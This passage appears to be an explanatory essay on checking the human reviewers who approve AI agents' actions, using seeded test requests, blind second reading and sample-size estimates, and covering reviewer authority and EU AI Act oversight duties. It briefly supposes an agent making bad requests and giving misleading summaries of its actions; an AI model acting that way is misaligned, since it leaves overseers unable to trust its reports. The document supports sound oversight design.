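Qualification shows what somebody could do on the day of the test. To find out how they perform at four in the morning six months later, the desk needs seeded tests, which the spare can prepare in hours when nobody needs relief:

1. The spare copies a real request and changes one detail to make it bad, such as the account number on an invoice.
2. A second qualified person confirms that a competent reviewer should refuse it, using only what the screen shows.
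3. The approval system inserts the test at a random time. It blocks the action from running, whatever the reviewer decides.
4. The reviewer approves, refuses or escalates the request. The system records the decision, the time taken and how long the reviewer has been on watch.
5. The system immediately tells the reviewer that it was a test, and whether they caught it.
6. The system keeps the result out of the agent's own history, so that the next watch doesn't inherit a refusal of something the agent never asked for.

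The third step needs the most care. If the block depended on the reviewer refusing, the test would itself be a dangerous request.

Schwaninger and Wales, in *One year later*, trace the idea to a 1964 remark by the psychologist Donald Broadbent about radar monitors and industrial inspectors. Airports now use threat image projection, which adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag. A screener who suspects something presses a button, and the system reveals whether the threat was fictional. If it was, the screener has to examine the bag again without the added image, because the bag might also contain a real threat. A review desk that altered a live request instead of a copy to test a reviewer would need the same rule.

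*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed almost 1.2 million of these tests, taken by 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. It compared the results with those of about 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who caught more projected threats also caught more real items. A screener whose score was one standard deviation above average had about 46% higher odds of passing a covert test. Screeners passed 79% of covert tests overall, so this corresponds to a pass rate of roughly 85%.

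This is good evidence that such tests measure something real, but it comes from one airport, and an earlier study found the relationship in only one of two data sets. Screeners also caught a larger share of projected threats than of real ones, so a reviewer who catches 90% of seeded tests will probably catch fewer than 90% of real bad requests. The score is therefore more useful for tracking changes over time than for estimating safety.

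The airport's average score rose over the four years. Buser and colleagues couldn't tell whether screeners had become better at finding threats or had grown familiar with the test images, although the airport replaced at least 10% of the images every year.

### How many tests a desk needs

Suppose a reviewer's true catch rate is about 80%. The number of tests needed to estimate it within a margin d, with 95% confidence, is approximately

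n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²,

where p is the catch rate. For p = 0.8 and a margin of ten percentage points, this gives 3.84 × 0.16 / 0.01, or about 61 tests. Halving the margin takes four times as many.

If one request in a hundred is a test, a reviewer who decides 200 requests a day gets two tests a day. A desk that receives 100 requests an hour around the clock handles 24 tests a day.

| Margin of error | Tests needed | One reviewer | Whole desk |
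|---|---|---|---|
| ±20 points | 15 | 8 working days | Less than a day |
| ±10 points | 61 | 31 working days | 2.5 days |
| ±5 points | 246 | 123 working days | 10 days |

A manager can therefore learn within days that the desk has a problem, but needs about six weeks to get even a rough figure for one reviewer. The manager needs both figures because the desk's average can hide one weak reviewer.

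Comparing two catch rates takes far more tests than estimating one. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the catch rate from 80% to 70%, the desk needs about 290 tests in each condition. This applies to the comparisons suggested earlier, such as the start of a watch against the end, or the days before a week away against the days after. One reviewer would take too long to supply that many tests, but the desk could pool everyone's results and finish in about 24 days if the tests split evenly between the two conditions.

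Ranking reviewers is harder still. At the airport, it took 93 tests per screener to rank them with moderate reliability in the first six months. In the last six months it took 189, because most screeners were scoring so well that chance accounted for more of the differences between them. Buser and colleagues advise a higher standard for decisions that affect a person's job, which took 214 tests on average. Ten tests are far too few, so a manager who disciplines a reviewer for missing three of them is mostly punishing bad luck. At two tests a day, a reviewer would need about five months to take 214.

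A desk that holds only irreversible actions, by contrast, gets too few tests at a 1% rate. With eight requests an hour, the whole desk gets about two tests a day, and 61 would take a month. Making one request in ten a test cuts the wait to about three days. The reviewers have time for the extra tests, which also give them something to examine during a quiet watch.

The desk should run tests during ordinary watches with the usual people. A naval officer quoted by Martinovic complained that commanders lent specialists from his destroyer to other ships just before those crews' tests, which made the crews look better trained than they were. A company would mislead itself in the same way if it put its best reviewer on the queue for an audit.

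### Blind second reading

Seeded tests can contain only mistakes that somebody thought of. To look for others, the spare can review a random sample of real requests that colleagues have already decided, without seeing their decisions, names or notes. When the two decisions differ, a third person investigates. The spare should also check the agent's summary against the raw record of its actions, a form of audit that Mitchell and colleagues recommend. Otherwise, both reviewers could rely on the same misleading summary and agree on a wrong decision.

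Suppose the spare rereads 2% of the 2,400 requests that reviewers at a busy desk decide each day. That is 48 requests, or about an hour and a half at two minutes each. If one request in a thousand is bad and the first reviewers catch 80% of the bad ones, they miss roughly one every two days. The spare's sample would include a missed one about every 104 days. Rereading is therefore a very slow way to measure a catch rate, though the spare can improve the odds of finding a miss by sampling more heavily from irreversible actions.

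The second reading is much better at finding unnecessary refusals and differences in standards, because these are common enough to appear in a small sample. Seeded tests, as described here, contain only bad requests, so a reviewer who refused everything would score 100% on them, but the second reading would expose that reviewer within a day.

Approval rates and reading times can't replace either check. When bad requests are rare, even a perfect reviewer approves nearly everything. A reviewer who spends a minute on each request may be reading closely or looking at a phone. Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for review times that fall while approvals stay constant. This warning sign is easy to monitor, but it can mislead, since the English breast-screening experts sped up without missing more cancers.

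The results of the two checks are most informative together:

| Seeded tests | Second reading | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Most caught | Few disagreements | The desk handles familiar kinds of bad request well |
| Most caught | Many disagreements | The tests are too easy or recognisable, or reviewers apply different standards |
| Many missed | Few disagreements | The second reader may be approving out of habit too |
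| Many missed | Many disagreements | Some reviewers need rest, training or a smaller workload |

### When reviewers recognise the tests

Reviewers who can spot a test will pass it without reading other requests more carefully. Screeners at one international airport considered about a third of the projected threat images unrealistic, and *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, by Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, warns that artificial-looking images could undermine the method. In an approval queue, the giveaway might be a customer who doesn't exist or an agent with no earlier requests. Copying real requests avoids most of these giveaways. If reviewers take turns as the spare, the system must also avoid giving them tests they wrote.

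Reviewers may also come to assume that anything suspicious is a test. They would then correctly refuse a real attack but not report it, expecting the system to identify it as a test. The desk should treat every refused request as real until the system identifies it as a test. If it never does, somebody should find out why the agent made the request.

Tests may also improve reviewers' attention, because people miss more of what they rarely see. If one real request in a thousand is bad and the desk adds one test per hundred requests, reviewers see bad requests about eleven times as often. Airports use projected threats partly for this reason. The benefit may extend only to bad requests that resemble the tests, which is a reason to vary them. A good catch rate also might not last if the company stopped the tests to save money.

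Testing is a form of workplace surveillance, and Mitchell and colleagues warn that managers may use the data for other purposes. They propose that a missed test lead to a break, a change of task or retraining. Reviewers should know that the tests exist, as the screeners did at the airport Buser and colleagues studied, and should see their own results.

### Authority to refuse

Noticing a bad request doesn't help if the reviewer doesn't feel able to refuse it. On the McCain, senior officers did not challenge the captain when he ordered the controls split near other ships, according to the U.S. Navy, and nobody questioned the helmsman's report that he had lost steering.

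A reviewer needs the right to refuse a request, or to hold it while investigating, without penalty for the delay, so managers should leave the time an agent spends waiting out of the reviewer's performance record. A request that nobody decides before its deadline should expire, because automatic approval would treat delay as consent. A manager may overrule a refusal, but must log the decision under their own name and give a reason. Some reviewers will be too cautious, and the second reading is a fairer way to find them than counting the hours lost to their refusals.

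The European Union's AI Act makes authority a legal requirement for some systems. Article 14 requires companies that supply high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, watch for anomalies, stay aware of automation bias and interpret the output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse that output and stop the system. For certain systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, two competent people must normally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

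Article 26 requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. A reviewer who risks a bad appraisal for every delay would arguably lack that authority. Neither article sets a minimum catch rate, a maximum workload or a length of watch. Mitchell and colleagues object that rules of this kind do not account for whether overseers can realistically do what is expected of them at each decision.

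The duties apply only to systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or assess whether people can repay loans. An agent that edits ordinary business software or pays routine invoices would usually fall outside them. The duties were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation that came into force six days earlier postponed them, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 to those built into regulated products, according to the leasing industry association Leaseurope. A company whose agents rank job applicants therefore has about a year to qualify its overseers, while a hospital whose agent is part of a regulated medical device may have until August 2028.
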